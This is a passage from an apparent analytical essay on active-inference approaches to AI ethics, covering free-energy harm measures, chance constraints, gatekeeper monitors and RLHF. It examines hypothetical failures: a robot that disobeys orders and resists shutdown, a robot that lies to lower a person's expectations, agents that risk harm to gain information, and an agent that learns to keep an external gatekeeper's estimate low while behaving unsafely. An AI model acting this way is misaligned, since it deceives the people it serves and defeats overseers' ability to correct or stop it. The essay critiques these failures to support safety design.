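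The robot may also disobey an order when it predicts that obeying would cause more harm. Suppose Henry tells it not to call a doctor, and it predicts that his untreated infection would disrupt his life for weeks. It would call the doctor, because it obeys only to reduce harm. Da Costa and colleagues accept that their agents would do what makes people better off by this measure, even against explicit orders. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. This seems wise, but the formula doesn't supply that limit, so somebody has to impose it. The robot could also have a reason to resist it. If it predicts that Henry would do badly without its help, an order to switch itself off conflicts with the First Law.

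The First Law can change with experience too. In Da Costa and colleagues' formula, the preferred level of harm depends on the agent's past data, which they present as a way for the agent to learn preferences. Suppose the robot keeps a tally of Henry's days, starting with 95 of low harm and five of high harm. Henry then has 100 bad days after a bereavement, which raises the probability of high harm to 0.525. If the tally also serves as the preference, the robot now slightly prefers Henry to be miserable, as the agent in the heated room came to prefer the cold. A designer could prevent this by fixing the preference in advance, but that would remove the flexibility that Da Costa and colleagues want.

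### How cautious is expected free energy?

Da Costa and colleagues claim that agents of this kind are cautious for two reasons. The risk term leads them to avoid outcomes that are improbable under their preferences. The ambiguity term leads them to investigate an unfamiliar situation before pursuing their goals in it, as when an assistant asks what a user meant before starting a task.

They describe the risk term as *mode-seeking*, meaning it concentrates on the peak of the preferred distribution. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) instead distinguishes an *evidence objective*, which encourages an agent to seek the peak, from a *divergence objective*, which encourages it to match the whole distribution. The risk term is a divergence, which is why the agent in the heated room preferred being warm nine times in ten to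 being warm all the time.

Suppose a robot looks after 100 care home residents and prefers low harm to high by 0.95 to 0.05 for each of them, independently. A plan that keeps everyone safe has a risk of 5.13 nats. A plan that exposes each resident to an independent 5% chance of high harm has a risk of zero, because it matches the preference exactly. If the plans are equally ambiguous, the robot chooses the dangerous one more than 99% of the time, and about five residents suffer high harm. The preference therefore has to be much sharper than the designer's forecast of what is achievable. With a preference of 0.9999 for low harm, the safe plan has a risk of only 0.01 nats, and the dangerous plan has a far higher risk.

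An agent may still risk an outcome to which it gives a very low preference. If a robot gives a fatal fall a preferred probability of one in a million, a plan with a 1% chance of such a fall has a risk of 0.08 nats. The robot will favour that plan over a safe one if the risky plan is 0.1 nats less ambiguous. Only a preferred probability of exactly zero would make the risk infinite and rule out any plan that could cause the fall.

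Ambiguity can also make the agent prefer harm. Suppose Henry smiles 70% of the time when he is well and cries 99% of the time when he is not. His suffering is then less ambiguous than his contentment by 0.55 nats. A robot that prefers low harm by only 0.6 to 0.4 scores his contentment at 1.12 and his suffering at 0.97. Lower scores are better, so it prefers him to suffer. If its preference is 0.95 to 0.05, the scores are 0.66 and 3.05, and it prefers him to be well.

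Finally, investigation is cautious only when it is safe. Asking Henry whether he is allergic to penicillin reduces uncertainty, and so does giving him some, but the penicillin could hurt him. An agent can tell that asking is safer only if it already knows roughly what penicillin does to people who are allergic to it. The claim about caution seems right for an agent with a sharp preference, a sound forecast and a harmless way to learn more, but none of these follows from the rule for choosing plans.

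### Adding up everyone's free energy

Da Costa and colleagues suggest that their First Law might eventually extend to every agent in an ecosystem. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, start from that position. The name stands for Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic, and the framework is meant to avoid taking human morality as its model. Its agent chooses the action with the lowest total expected free energy for all N agents, plus a term for uncertainty about the environment:

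G(global) = E[F₁] + E[F₂] + … + E[F_N] + F(environment)

The design has three layers. A perception layer uses neural networks to model the surroundings. A reasoning layer uses three kinds of logic to rule out actions that break, or would probably break, its principles. *Deontic logic* represents what the agent must do, may do and must not do. *Standpoint logic* represents how things look to each party. *Subjective logic* splits the agent's confidence in a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. A selection layer then picks the remaining action with the lowest total.

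Lerma and Peñaloza illustrate this with a drought in the imaginary Arid Valley, where an agent divides water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. One plan gives 70% to the first community, 30% to the second and nothing to the sanctuary. The other gives each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. They say the first plan may satisfy more immediate obligations, while the second may do better in the long run by preserving biodiversity. The agent picks the plan with the lower total.

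But they don't calculate either total. The example shows how the parts are supposed to fit together, but not that the agent would choose the fairer plan or that anyone would be better off. It also leaves the role of the rules unclear. One rule says that a community may not go without water for more than a day. In the description of the layers, such a rule removes actions before the agent compares them, but in the valley example the agent may choose the second plan even if it conflicts with short-term obligations. If those obligations include the water rule, the agent could leave a village without water for more than a day.

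The answer also depends on what the villagers are used to. Suppose the second community has always received 30%, and each community gives a probability of 0.9 to its usual share. The first plan causes the communities 0.21 nats of surprise in total, and the second causes 4.61. Half of the 4.61 comes from the second community's surprise at getting more water than before. Unless the communities' models also include thirst, the sanctuary has to contribute more than 4.39 nats to change the result.

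Adding free energies across such different parties assumes that a nat means the same for all of them. A person who remembers the exact order of a shuffled pack of cards registers far more surprise than someone who notices only that it is shuffled. A machine in the valley with 1,000 sensors, each adding 0.1 nats of surprise, would count for 100 nats and outweigh both villages. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty when they say that an agent must choose carefully how coarsely to represent another agent's model.

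In the environmental term, Lerma and Peñaloza measure the sanctuary's stability by the entropy of its mix of species. They clearly want to preserve variety, but a term that counts uncertainty as bad would score a single surviving species, with an entropy of zero, as better than ten equally common species, with an entropy of 2.30 nats.

Two further features could harm the people with the least influence. If data from the second community are very uncertain, the agent may give that community's needs less priority, so a village could receive less water because nobody has counted its inhabitants. The agent also learns to adjust the weight of its obligations to reduce total free energy. An obligation that often conflicts with this aim will tend to weaken, although obligations were presumably included to limit how the agent pursues it.

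Lerma and Peñaloza also note that the calculation may be intractable for large groups, that the interaction of neural networks with logic may be hard to interpret, and that they have no formal guarantee that the agent would be safe. But their framework allows norms that don't reduce to surprise, which it needs if surprise is a poor measure of harm.

### Harms that people expect and benefits they don't

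The table applies the definition of harm to what might happen to a woman whose husband hits her most evenings and to a patient who expects to hear that her cancer has returned.

| Event | Probability under the person's model | Harm (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A violent evening | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A peaceful evening | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The cancer has returned | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The cancer has gone | 0.02 | 3.91 |

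The ranking is backwards in both cases. An agent using these figures would rate the violence as less harmful than an evening without it, and the patient's recovery as the worst event in the table.

Defenders can answer that the woman's model contains deeper expectations, such as being free of pain. Suppose her body gives pain a probability of 0.01, whatever happens around her. A violent evening then adds 4.61 nats, for a total of 4.66, while the peaceful one comes to 3.01. This gives the right answer, but it changes the definition. The log evidence for a single model includes everything the model has learned about how events go together:

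−ln P(violence, pain) = −ln P(violence) − ln P(pain | violence)

She has learned that being hit hurts, so her model may give pain a probability of 0.99 when he hits her. The pain then adds only 0.01 nats, and the total for the violent evening is 0.06. To count the pain properly, the agent needs a preference against it that is separate from her forecast, as in Champion and colleagues' version of active inference. Da Costa and colleagues don't separate the two, because they rely on the idea that expectations are preferences. They do say that a person's model describes how things *should* behave from her perspective, which suggests they mean something more like her preferences. But these would be difficult to infer from her behaviour, since a woman who stays because she has nowhere to go may act much like one who is content.

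A longer horizon helps in some cases. If the husband's violence is erratic, it might cause her 1 nat of surprise a night. Leaving might cause 60 nats from the upheaval and then 0.2 a night, so an agent that looked more than 75 nights ahead would help her leave. If he hits her at the same time every night, causing 0.05 nats, leaving never reduces her total surprise. In the First Law, the agent's horizon is also its estimate of the person's own, so it may overlook a danger she hasn't thought about. Da Costa and colleagues expect that protecting several people will extend the horizon to that of whoever looks furthest ahead. But an agent that looks further ahead also needs a rule for what to record when someone dies. If a person who no longer has any data counts as suffering no harm, a sudden death could lower her lifetime total, much as the SMiRL agent lowered its total by ending the game.

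Other people may notice what she has stopped noticing. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that an AI should help people with different world models understand one another, instead of fitting itself to one person's preferences. He thinks differences between people let a society detect errors that no single model would reveal, as when a sister is shocked by the bruises. This is a good reason to consult more than one model, but it doesn't settle whose shock should count, since the same sister might be just as shocked to learn that the woman wants to become a nun.

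The patient's good news needs a different reply, since nobody wants to remove such surprises from life. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* (Kiverstein and Miller, 2023), which Da Costa and colleagues cite for their definition, explains how uncertainty can contribute to flourishing. Playful people have learned that they can tolerate and explore uncertainty in some safe situations. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* describes the pleasure of challenges at the edge of one's ability, when a person reduces error faster than expected. On this view, someone could enjoy solving a crossword because she began with so much uncertainty.

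These accounts are more plausible, but they replace the original measure. Suppose two people each have 1 nat of surprise now. One is making sense of a new city and had 3 nats an hour ago, while the other has just lost his way home and had 0.2. The original measure assigns both the same harm, while an account based on the rate of change would distinguish them. But the rate of change can also mislead. A new prisoner who gradually works out when the guards will beat him is also reducing his prediction errors, perhaps faster than he expected.

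Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, link good and bad feeling to an agent's confidence in its model of how to act, which they treat as an estimate of how well the model fits overall. This explains why the patient can be delighted and astonished at once, since she suddenly has plans she can carry out. By this measure, a marriage in which nothing the woman does makes any difference would probably count as bad, but one in which she has learned exactly how to placate her husband might count as good. A man whose accountant is robbing him may also have every confidence in his plans, so confidence is a sign of how people feel about their lives, but it can be mistaken.

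We can check any of these measures by asking people how they are. *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework* (Smith, Varshney and colleagues, 2022) notes that research on subjective well-being has relied mainly on such reports. A formula that rated the patient's recovery as a disaster would fail this check. The check works less well for people who have learned to ask for little, because they may say they are fine when they are not.

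### Making people expect less

An agent can reduce its own surprise by changing the world or its model, and it can reduce another person's surprise by changing the world or that person's beliefs. Changing the person's beliefs is sometimes clearly helpful. If a man in a cold room wrongly thinks the heater is on, telling him the truth lowers his free energy. The agent can lower it further by repairing the heater or by teaching him to expect the cold.

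The robot faces a similar choice with Henry, who expects company. It could invite his daughter, who comes 70% of the time, for an expected harm of 0.76 nats a day. Or it could persuade him that his family has lost interest in him, so that he gives an afternoon alone a probability of 0.9. If the robot then invites nobody, his harm is 0.11 nats a day. Under this definition, Henry is harmed less when he is alone and has given up hope of company than when his daughter usually visits.

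Da Costa and colleagues warn that agents with good models of people could manipulate them, but here the robot would manipulate Henry to satisfy the First Law. A designer could prevent this by measuring Henry's surprise under the model he had before the robot intervened. His afternoon alone would then still count as 2.30 nats of harm, and persuading him would not reduce that number.

Freezing Henry's model also causes a problem. If he lost a leg, every day would be surprising under his old model, and a physiotherapist who taught him what he could still do would get no credit for it. *A Bayesian framework* treats becoming able to accept a wider range of states as part of a rich life. Unlike the robot, which changes Henry's expectations by lying and leaves him with less, the physiotherapist changes them truthfully, with his agreement, and leaves him able to do more. A better rule might therefore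 allow an agent to change people's expectations only with accurate information and their consent. The designer would have to add these requirements of honesty and autonomy, because a lie can reduce surprise as effectively as the truth.

### Stability without empathy

People might also benefit one another without anyone estimating harm. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of gut bacteria, which are generally aligned with their host although presumably none of them knows what the host wants. They therefore ask which patterns of interaction would maximise well-being for each member of a group, and suggest an answer in terms of equilibrium.

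Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) introduced the free-energy equilibrium in *Free-Energy Equilibria*. It extends the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, to agents with limited rationality and possibly mistaken models. Each agent minimises a free energy that measures how far its beliefs about the future are from its preferences. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) states a related theorem for agents that form coalitions, in which the most any agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/β, where β measures how precisely the agents follow their preferences.

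Such results concern stability, and a stable arrangement isn't necessarily good for everyone in it. Suppose two boats arrive at a lock every morning. If one goes first while the other waits, the first crew suffers 1 nat of harm and the waiting crew suffers 3. If both wait, each crew suffers 2, and if both push forward, each suffers 6. Once one crew always goes first, the other suffers less by waiting than by pushing forward, so the inequality can last for years.

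A stable arrangement may also be worse for everyone. Two neighbours who share a pump might each have 1 nat of harm if both maintain it and 2 if neither does, while anyone who maintains it alone has 4. If both neglect it, neither gains by starting work alone. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated active inference agents playing Chicken and Stag Hunt, two standard games with the same structure as the lock and the pump. The agents settled into stable but unequal or inferior outcomes, and they did not necessarily minimise expected free energy for the group as a whole.

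Concern for others doesn't remove the difficulty if it is one-sided, as it was for the exploited agents that Albarracin and colleagues studied. Da Costa and colleagues are more hopeful about groups whose members all have the same model and preferences. Simulations suggest that populations can come to share these by themselves, though perhaps only over evolutionary time, and each member's goal is then also the group's. But a population may come to agree over that time because those who differed left no descendants. Agreement reached within a lifetime can also be unjust. If the women on the village council come to expect and prefer their own silence, everyone's model fits and nobody has a reason to speak.

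Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation by comparing these equilibria with the outcome if the agents minimised their free energy jointly. They draw on *mechanism design*, the study of how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to good outcomes. Joint minimisation would get the pump repaired, since that reduces the neighbours' total from 4 nats to 2. It would not help the second crew at the lock, because the total is 4 nats whether one crew always goes first, they take turns, or both hesitate. Taking turns is also stable and gives each crew an average of 2 nats, but somebody has to care how the total is divided and propose the rule.

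## Soft preferences, hard limits and outside checks

Designers have to decide where to implement a proposed rule. In active inference, they usually put it in the agent's prior preference by giving the unwanted outcome a low probability. They could instead restrict the forecasts the agent may settle on, or have a separate program watch the agent and step in.

### What a low probability costs

A robot carries medicine through a hospital and should not knock anyone over. Its designer gives a collision a preferred probability of 0.001, so a collision has a surprise of 6.91 nats. But the robot multiplies that surprise by the chance of a collision, so a 10% chance adds only 0.69 nats to a plan's expected surprise.

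The robot also prefers being on time to being late, by 0.9 to 0.1. It arrives on time on 50% of trips along the main corridor and 90% of trips that take a shortcut through a crowded waiting room. The shortcut lowers the expected surprise about lateness from 1.20 nats to 0.33. This reduction is larger than the expected surprise added by the collision risk, so the robot favours the shortcut. The full risk term, which also accounts for entropy, leads to the same choice.

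Lowering the preferred probability of a collision has a limited effect, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm. Lowering it to one in a million doubles the penalty for a collision, to 13.8 nats, which is enough to keep this robot in the corridor. But if the chance of a collision were 1%, the preferred probability would have to be about 10⁻³⁸ to keep the robot there.

Some trade-offs of this kind are reasonable, since nobody could drive an ambulance without accepting a small risk of hurting someone. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) describes preferences as constraints of varying precision and intelligent behaviour as satisfying many of them at once. In this sense, the rule against collisions and the wish to be punctual differ only in how much weight the agent gives to breaking them. The people in the waiting room depend on how those weights compare,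 although the designer may never have worked that out.

Giving a harmful outcome a low preferred probability can also fail to deter an agent when a harmless outcome has the same low probability. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, gave simulated agents a preferred probability of 0.998 for a reward and 0.001 each for a loss and for nothing happening. One task was a grid with two goal squares, one with a reward and one with a loss, and a detour that revealed which was which. The standard active inference agent never took the detour but went straight to the nearest goal, and it found the reward in 45% of 200 trials.

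Under the agent's original preferences, a step on which nothing happened carried a penalty of 6.91 nats, the same as a loss. Picking a goal at random carried half that penalty on average, so gambling was better than waiting. When Kouw changed the preferences to make a loss worse than waiting, the agent took the detour every time and found the reward in all but one trial.

### Harm in order to learn

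Information can outweigh a prohibition too. Suppose an agent runs a town's electricity supply and does not know whether the backup generators at three clinics work. Each clinic's generator has a 50% chance of working, so cutting the power for a minute would give the agent 2.08 nats of information. If the cut carries a 10% chance of a patient's death, and death has a preferred probability of 0.001, the expected penalty is 0.69 nats. If no other factors affect the choice, cutting the power scores 1.39 nats better than leaving it on, and the agent cuts it 80% of the time.

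*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes this drive as the urge to answer "what would happen if I did that?" Sajid and colleagues point out that an active inference agent with uninformative preferences, and therefore no goal, is still curious. A designer therefore could not make the agent leave the patients alone just by omitting them from its preferences.

One remedy is to make information count for less. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study agents that score each possible test as follows:

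score = β × expected information gain − expected penalty

The *curiosity coefficient*, β, sets how much penalty the agent will accept for each nat of information. The agent above cuts the power if β is more than 0.33.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent will eventually assign arbitrarily low probability to false hypotheses. One condition is that β is large enough for the information from at least one available test to outweigh that test's penalty. If the agent can get the same information by asking the clinics' engineers, with a penalty of 0.1 nats, a β of 0.05 is enough, and asking always scores better than cutting the power. If cutting the power is the only test, the guarantee requires a β of at least 0.33, the point at which the agent becomes willing to risk a patient's life. The designer then has to choose between accepting that risk and losing the guarantee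 that the agent will learn the truth.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) adjusts the coefficient automatically. It raises curiosity when useful information is scarce relative to the penalty, and lowers it as the agent resolves its uncertainty. This makes sense for tuning a laboratory process, but if the penalty included injuries, the agent would become more willing to cause them where it had no safer way to learn.

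In one case in Kouw's experiments, stronger curiosity made the agent perform worse. He required the agent's plans to yield a minimum amount of information and had the program find the weight on information that achieved this, rather than choosing the weight himself. In the main tests no plan could yield enough, so the weight rose to its cap of 1,000. At that weight, 0.007 nats of information outweighs a guaranteed loss.

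In one task, the agent could test an unfamiliar gate or visit a cue showing which goal held the reward, but it had no time for both. In each of the first 29 trials it tested the gate and then had to guess the goal, and it was right 34% of the time. After that it visited the cue and was always right. Over 200 trials it made about 19 mistakes, compared with nine for a standard agent, which gave information a weight of one and stopped testing the gate after trial 15. If each mistake had been an injury, the stronger curiosity would have caused about ten more injuries. Another version of the agent, which lost its memory of the gate after every trial, never stopped testing it. A robot that restarts each morning without its memory could repeat a harmful experiment in the same way.

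### Giving the outcome a probability of zero

Setting the preferred probability of a collision to zero would put an infinite penalty on even a tiny chance of one, as with the care robot and the fatal fall. This seems to be how a moral prohibition should work.

But almost every plan open to the hospital robot carries some chance of a collision. Someone may step out of a doorway in an empty corridor, or trip over the robot while it stands still. If the preference concerns sensor readings, and the bump sensor gives a false alarm once in a thousand trips, every plan includes some chance of the forbidden reading, even without a collision. All plans then have an infinite penalty, and the usual rule gives each a weight of exp(−∞), or zero. The robot therefore cannot choose between them, even if one has a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision and another has a 50% chance.

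The program still has to choose an action. It could keep the robot where it is, which might leave a patient without medicine, or pick the plan with the lowest chance of a collision. A programmer might also replace the zero probability with a very small one, such as 10⁻¹⁶. The penalty for a collision is then 36.8 nats, and a 1% chance of one adds 0.37 nats, which is less than the shortcut saves. The prohibition is soft again, although the designer may believe it is absolute.

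Kouw had the same difficulty with his information requirement. When no plan satisfied it, the constrained problem had no solution, and his cap on the weight determined what the agent did. A designer who uses absolute limits therefore has to plan for cases where the agent cannot respect them all.

Absolute limits work better on an agent's own actions than on outcomes. The robot can almost always obey a rule against entering an operating theatre, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will ever trip over it.

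### Hard goals, soft goals and prescribed routes

When researchers call a preference "hard", they usually mean that it gives unwanted outcomes probabilities near zero, not exactly zero. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* compares hard and soft preferences in a grid of nine squares. The agents start in the top left corner and have four moves to reach the bottom right. They can see where they are but have to learn what their actions do. Six of the 256 possible move sequences reach the goal.

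The experiment has four types of agent, with ten agents of each type and 200 attempts per agent. The soft preferences here give more probability to squares nearer the target. For two of the types, the target changes at each step to mark out a route, which the study calls *goal shaping*.

| Preference | Success | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a route | All ten agents succeeded from the eighth attempt on | One route, and less about the rest of the grid |
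| Soft, with a route | Mostly successful, with occasional failures throughout | One route, and less about the rest of the grid |
| Hard, without a route | A drop around attempt 50, then usually at least 60% | All six routes |
| Soft, without a route | A deeper drop around attempt 50, then usually at least 60% | All six routes |

Among agents without a route, those with soft preferences did slightly better, spending 15% of their time on the goal square compared with 14.2% for the others. The study suggests, but did not test, that agents without a route might cope better if one of the paths were blocked.

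The failures are more interesting for ethics, because some plans scored well only because the agents did not know where they led. Suppose the preference gives the goal square 0.992 and each other square 0.001. A plan that is certain to reach the goal on the fourth step spends three steps on other squares, so its total risk is 20.7 nats. If the agent has no idea where another plan leads and gives every square an equal chance at each of the four steps, that plan's total risk is only 15.8 nats. The unfamiliar plan scores better because a spread-out forecast is closer to the preference than a confident forecast of being on a square other than the goal.

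Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents also scored each plan on how well it fitted their observations, which counted against unfamiliar plans. They then took the action with the most support across all plans, rather than following the most probable plan.

This experiment had no forbidden squares, so it does not show how well a hard preference prevents harm. It does suggest that an agent is most reliable when its designer can specify a safe procedure step by step. But an agent that has learned only that procedure may know little about what to do when the procedure fails.

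### Capping the chance of a violation

A designer can also set a limit on probability directly. van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, do this with a *chance constraint*, which engineers already use to control uncertain systems. The designer picks a safe region and a maximum probability ε of being outside it. If q(x) is the agent's forecast of a quantity x, the constraint is:

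∫ q(x) dx ≥ 1 − ε, where the integral covers the safe region

The agent first makes its forecast without the constraint. If the chance of being outside the safe region is at most ε, it keeps that forecast. Otherwise it rescales the forecast. Suppose the forecast gives an 80% chance of being safe and ε is 0.01. The agent multiplies the safe part by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, and the unsafe part by 0.01/0.2, or 0.05. The forecast now gives a 99% chance of being safe, and the agent uses it to work out the action that would bring this about. In practice, the algorithm replaces the rescaled forecast with a bell curve, which extends slightly outside the region, so it repeats the correction until the excess is negligible.

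Van de Laar and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that has to stay above a height of 1 in a gusty wind:

next height = current height + climb + wind

The drone's inputs are its height and the wind's average and variance. With a wind variance of 0.2 and a cap of ε = 0.01, its expected height must be at least 2.04. It climbs if its expected height is lower and otherwise does nothing. It starts climbing from a greater height if the wind is more variable, the cap is stricter or it plans further ahead.

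The researchers compared the constrained drone with one that had an ordinary preference, a bell curve centred on a height of 2 with about 1% of its probability below 1. Each drone flew through a downdraught 10,000 times. The constrained drone mostly stayed within the 1% limit. The other drone regularly exceeded the limit and also wasted effort flying down whenever it was above 2.

The difference arises because a drone that steers for exactly 2 in this wind will be below 1 about 1.3% of the time, even though its preference assigns that outcome a probability of only 1%. A designer could fix this by centring the preference a little higher, but would first have to work out how much higher, which depends on the wind. With a chance constraint, the agent does that calculation, so the designer can state the limit in terms that someone living under the flight path would understand.

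The constraint can still give way to other aims. When van de Laar and colleagues added a preference for gentle movements, the drone climbed back more slowly and spent more time below the limit. The cap applies to the forecast, and the drone's actual climb is a compromise between that forecast and its other preferences.

A cap also gives an agent no reason to reduce risk further once it is below the cap. If the hospital robot is allowed a 1% chance of a collision, it might accept a 0.9% chance rather than a 0.1% chance to save a few seconds. And if it takes a 1% risk on each of 100 independent trips, the chance of at least one collision is about 63%. A designer could add a mild preference for lower risk below the cap and set a further limit for the whole day.

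Van de Laar's drone also does not seek information, because its version of free energy leaves out information gain. It will not investigate the wind, even when it could do so without endangering anyone. If a designer combined a cap on harm with Kouw's minimum for information, there might be no plan that satisfies both, as when the only test available to the agent with the clinics is to cut the power.

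### Gatekeepers on a simulated motorway

A limit can also be imposed from outside the agent. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a *gatekeeper*, a separate program that predicts what will happen under an agent's current policy and changes that policy if the risk is too high. The people with a stake in the outcome set the gatekeeper's preferences, which the agent does not see. Walters and colleagues hope this will make it harder for the agent to satisfy the preferences literally while defeating their purpose.

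They define *cumulative risk exposure* as the sum of the risks at each future step, with later steps counting for less. In general, this risk includes an information term, which a designer can reward or penalise. Walters and colleagues suggest penalising it where safety is critical. A gatekeeper that did so would add the 2.08 nats of information from the power cut to the risk it calculates, instead of subtracting them. But it would penalise asking the engineers for the same information just as heavily.

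The driving experiment drops the information term. What remains is ordinary expected loss with a discount factor γ:

cumulative risk = Σ γᵗ × expected loss at step t

The loss combines collisions, driving too close to other cars and straying from a target speed. If γ is 0.9 and a gatekeeper predicts losses of 0.6 now, 0.6 at the next step and 1.5 at the step after that, the cumulative risk is 2.36.

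The simulated motorway had 24 vehicles, of which twelve were background traffic and twelve started with an aggressive driving style called Hotshot. Gatekeepers controlled either four or all twelve of the Hotshot cars, which was a sixth or half of all traffic. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and averaged its risk estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers. If the average rose above 2.2, the gatekeeper switched its car to a Defensive style, and if it later fell below 1.8, the gatekeeper switched the car back to Hotshot. The gap between the two thresholds kept cars from switching back and forth.

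Walters and colleagues ran each arrangement 1,200 times. Four gatekeepers reduced crashes slightly compared with none. With twelve, crashes during the first half of the run were about as rare as among cars that always drove defensively, but they then became more common. Around step 25, the cars with twelve gatekeepers had a clearly lower loss than the always-Hotshot or always-Defensive cars, because they combined high speed with fairly safe driving. For most of a run, only 10% to 40% of the cars were driving defensively.

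Someone who cared only about preventing crashes would still do best to make every car drive defensively all the time. The gatekeepers' advantage depends on giving speed some weight in the loss, so speed can still outweigh safety, but in the gatekeeper's preferences instead of the car's. The experiment also provides little evidence about free energy in particular, because the risk it used is a standard expected loss. Each run tracked collisions for four of the studied cars, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that gatekeepers make the road safer for everyone.

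Averaging risk among neighbouring cars can hide a danger. If one car has a risk of 3 and two neighbours have a risk of 1 each, the average is 1.67, so all three may drive as Hotshots, including the one that is about to crash. In other cases, averaging makes a safe driver slow down for a neighbour in trouble, which is the cooperation the researchers wanted.

### Wrong models and the choice of a limit

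| Where the limit is | What somebody has to specify | What a wrong world model does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the preference | The probability of each outcome, relative to the others | The agent gives too little weight to harms it thinks unlikely | Whoever writes the preference, or the agent's history if it learns one |
| On the inference | A safe region and the highest acceptable chance of leaving it | The forecast stays within the cap while the real risk exceeds it | Whoever sets the region and the cap |
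| Outside the agent | A loss, a threshold and a safer policy to switch to | The gatekeeper misses the danger, unless its model is better than the agent's | Whoever runs the gatekeeper |

A mistaken forecast can weaken any of these limits. If the hospital robot thinks the shortcut has a 0.1% chance of a collision when the real chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.007 nats instead of 0.69. Even an infinite penalty has no effect on a plan if the robot gives a collision no chance. If the drone takes the wind's variance to be 0.2 when it is really 0.8, then at an expected height of 2.04 it will fall below its minimum height about 12% of the time, not the 1% it forecasts. Small errors about what counts as harm also add up. Li and colleagues' bound on an agent's total regret adds the largest possible gap between the estimated and the true penalty at every step.

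An outside check has an advantage here only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Walters and colleagues' gatekeepers could see everything relevant in their simulated futures, so the experiment does not show how they would cope with fog or an unfamiliar kind of driver. The cars also followed fixed rules and could not resist. A learning agent that found interruptions surprising might learn which behaviour keeps the gatekeeper's estimate below the threshold, and that behaviour may be unsafe.

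In all these studies, the researchers chose the limits themselves. Walters and colleagues picked their threshold of 2 by judgement because the risk had no natural units. In *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals*, De Vries (2023) imagines Sarah, a competent engineer, making such choices in practice. She has to build a four-legged robot that enters a building and turns off a valve. She specifies the robot's model and its preferences or constraints, and the software handles the rest, including how far ahead the robot plans.

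De Vries also wants the software to adapt some constraints by itself while the robot is working, to balance accuracy against the amount of computation. That is harmless for a constraint that only simplifies the mathematics. But if the software could adapt a cap on the chance of injuring someone, the robot might relax the cap to save computation, so Sarah would have to prevent the software from changing it. The people who work in the building have no say in the size of that cap unless she asks them or the law requires her to.

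## Language models: a learned prior altered by further training

The researchers who built those robots and gatekeepers chose each preference or limit directly, whereas a language model learns its initial distribution from data. Developers first train a neural network to predict a vast collection of text, most of it written by people, then use examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant. The assistant's behaviour depends on both stages.

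### One rule for cruel and kind passages

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model works through a passage one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the surprise of the token that actually follows:

loss = −ln p(next token | text so far)

Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of this loss. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that ordinary training of this kind amounts to reducing the divergence between the distribution of the training text and the model's distribution.

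Suppose ten stories contain the words "The prisoner begged for water, and the guard". In eight of them the guard laughs, and in two he fetches the water. A model that gives these endings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average surprise of 0.50 nats, the lowest possible. A model that reverses the probabilities has an average surprise of 1.33 nats. If eight of the ten guards had fetched the water, the two scores would swap, because the loss depends on how often each ending occurs, regardless of what happens to the prisoner.

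A SMiRL agent could shoot whatever disturbed it. A language model in pretraining cannot change what it has to predict, because its developers choose the text and its predictions do not affect which passage comes next. It cannot even retreat to the equivalent of a dark room by rereading one dull page. Pretraining therefore does not reward the model for making the world more predictable, although its output may later influence people, as published forecasts do. The ethical difficulty begins when developers use the model to generate text. If it gives a cruel reply a probability of 0.9 and they sample from it, about nine in ten users will receive that reply.

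### Reward as an added preference

Developers often change those probabilities with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply they prefer. It then gives each reply x a reward r(x). If the language model simply maximised reward, it would end up producing only the highest-scoring text, so someone who asked for a poem every morning would always get the same one. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward.

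Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With p(x) as the original probability of a reply and q(x) as the new one, the quantity to maximise is:

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β D( q ‖ p )

The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify each nat of divergence from p. To find the best q, write out the divergence and divide everything by −β:

−J(q)/β = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / [ p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] )

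The expression in square brackets does not add up to one over all replies, so let Z be its sum and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives:

−J(q)/β = −ln Z + D( q ‖ q* )

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*. The best distribution is therefore q*, which is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

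This has the form of variational free energy, the sum of a surprise and a divergence. The reply x takes the place of the hidden state, and the original model is the prior over replies. The "observation" is that the reply is satisfactory, which has probability exp(r(x)/β) if rewards are scaled so that none is above zero. By Bayes' rule, q* is the original model's distribution conditioned on the reply being satisfactory. If the reward were β times the log probability that a reply is inoffensive, q* would be the original model's distribution over inoffensive replies.

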